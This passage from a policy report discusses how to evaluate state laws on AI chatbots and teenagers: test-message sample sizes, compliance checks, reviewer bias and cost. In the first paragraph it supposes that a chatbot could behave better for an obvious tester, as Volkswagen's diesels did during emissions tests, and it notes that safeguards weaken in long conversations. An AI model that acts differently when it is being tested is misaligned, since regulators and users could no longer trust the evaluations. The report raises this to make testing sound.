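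Answers to test messages are a better measure. To have the same four in five chance of detecting an improvement from 80 to 90 per cent in states with a law, against no change elsewhere, testers need about 450 conversations in each of four groups (with and without the law, before and after), or 1,800 in total. They should vary the wording and include long conversations, because ChatGPT's safeguards weaken in those. Their accounts should look like those of ordinary teenagers. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run cleaner during them, and a chatbot could behave better for an obvious tester even if no one intended it. Companies' terms of use may forbid fake accounts, so a law would need to permit this kind of testing.

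Good answers to test messages matter only if they help real users, and the tests cannot show whether they do. Testers should also record whether companies comply, checking for themselves that notices and break reminders appear, because New York's agency found one problem where the auditors found 17. They should also track where users go if they leave a regulated product. FOSTA and the seizure of Backpage drove people to sites that the police knew less well, and a teenager who dislikes an age check might move to an exempt product, a foreign app or a model that runs on a home computer. Repeated surveys of teenagers, starting before the law takes effect, could detect these moves. Records of emergency visits for self-harm could also help because such visits are much more common than deaths, though they would be a crude guide to chatbots' effects.

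Fifteen laws are still too few to show which clause matters, because states that pass one strict rule tend to pass others. Companies could test the effect of individual rules with randomised comparisons, for example of different break reminders.

### Objections to reviews

Reviewers may be reluctant to conclude that a law failed. JCOTS would be reporting on a law it had recommended, so it would have some reason to judge the law favorably. The risk of bias is smaller than when a company reviews itself, because JCOTS has no obvious financial interest and answers to legislators of both chambers, but a university or the state auditor would be a safer choice. Companies could also shape the results by supplying most of the data, as manufacturers could when they estimated their own pollution. Tests by outsiders reduce that risk.

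Cost is a weaker objection. At 20 minutes each, 1,800 test conversations take 600 hours, or $30,000 at $50 an hour, not counting design and analysis. A thorough survey of teenagers would cost far more. Skilled people may be harder to find than money. According to Hendrix's interview with Kira Allmann, JCOTS has two full-time staff members to cover all of technology and science, and JCOTS says Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to enforce an AI law effectively. A state in that position could share one evaluation with several others, since they are mostly regulating the same few companies.

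Legislators who worry that a review would delay action can start it alongside the law instead of requiring it to finish before the law can pass. A four-year study might still finish too late to be useful, because the chatbots it began with would be gone. Sending chatbots the same test messages every year would give a rougher answer sooner.

Reviews can also do harm when people misread them. Opponents could cite a study too small to detect an effect as grounds for repealing a useful law. A sunset clause adds to the risk, because the law can lapse when legislators are merely deadlocked, and companies that expect it to lapse have less reason to comply. It would be safer to require legislators to hold a hearing and vote on the findings while the law stays in force. A law may also be justified even if it doesn't reduce the number of incidents. For example, few people would want to legalise fake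 nude pictures of classmates because a ban had failed to make them rarer.

The most common failure is that nobody follows up. Even where auditors return, progress can be slow. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a follow-up that found New York City had only partly carried out the recommendations of a 2023 audit of its own use of AI. In December 2025 the city council ordered another check. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires the technology department to study how algorithms and hiring software affect people who work for the city, and to report within three months of finishing the study. The law is repealed once the report is submitted, but it sets no deadline for finishing the study.
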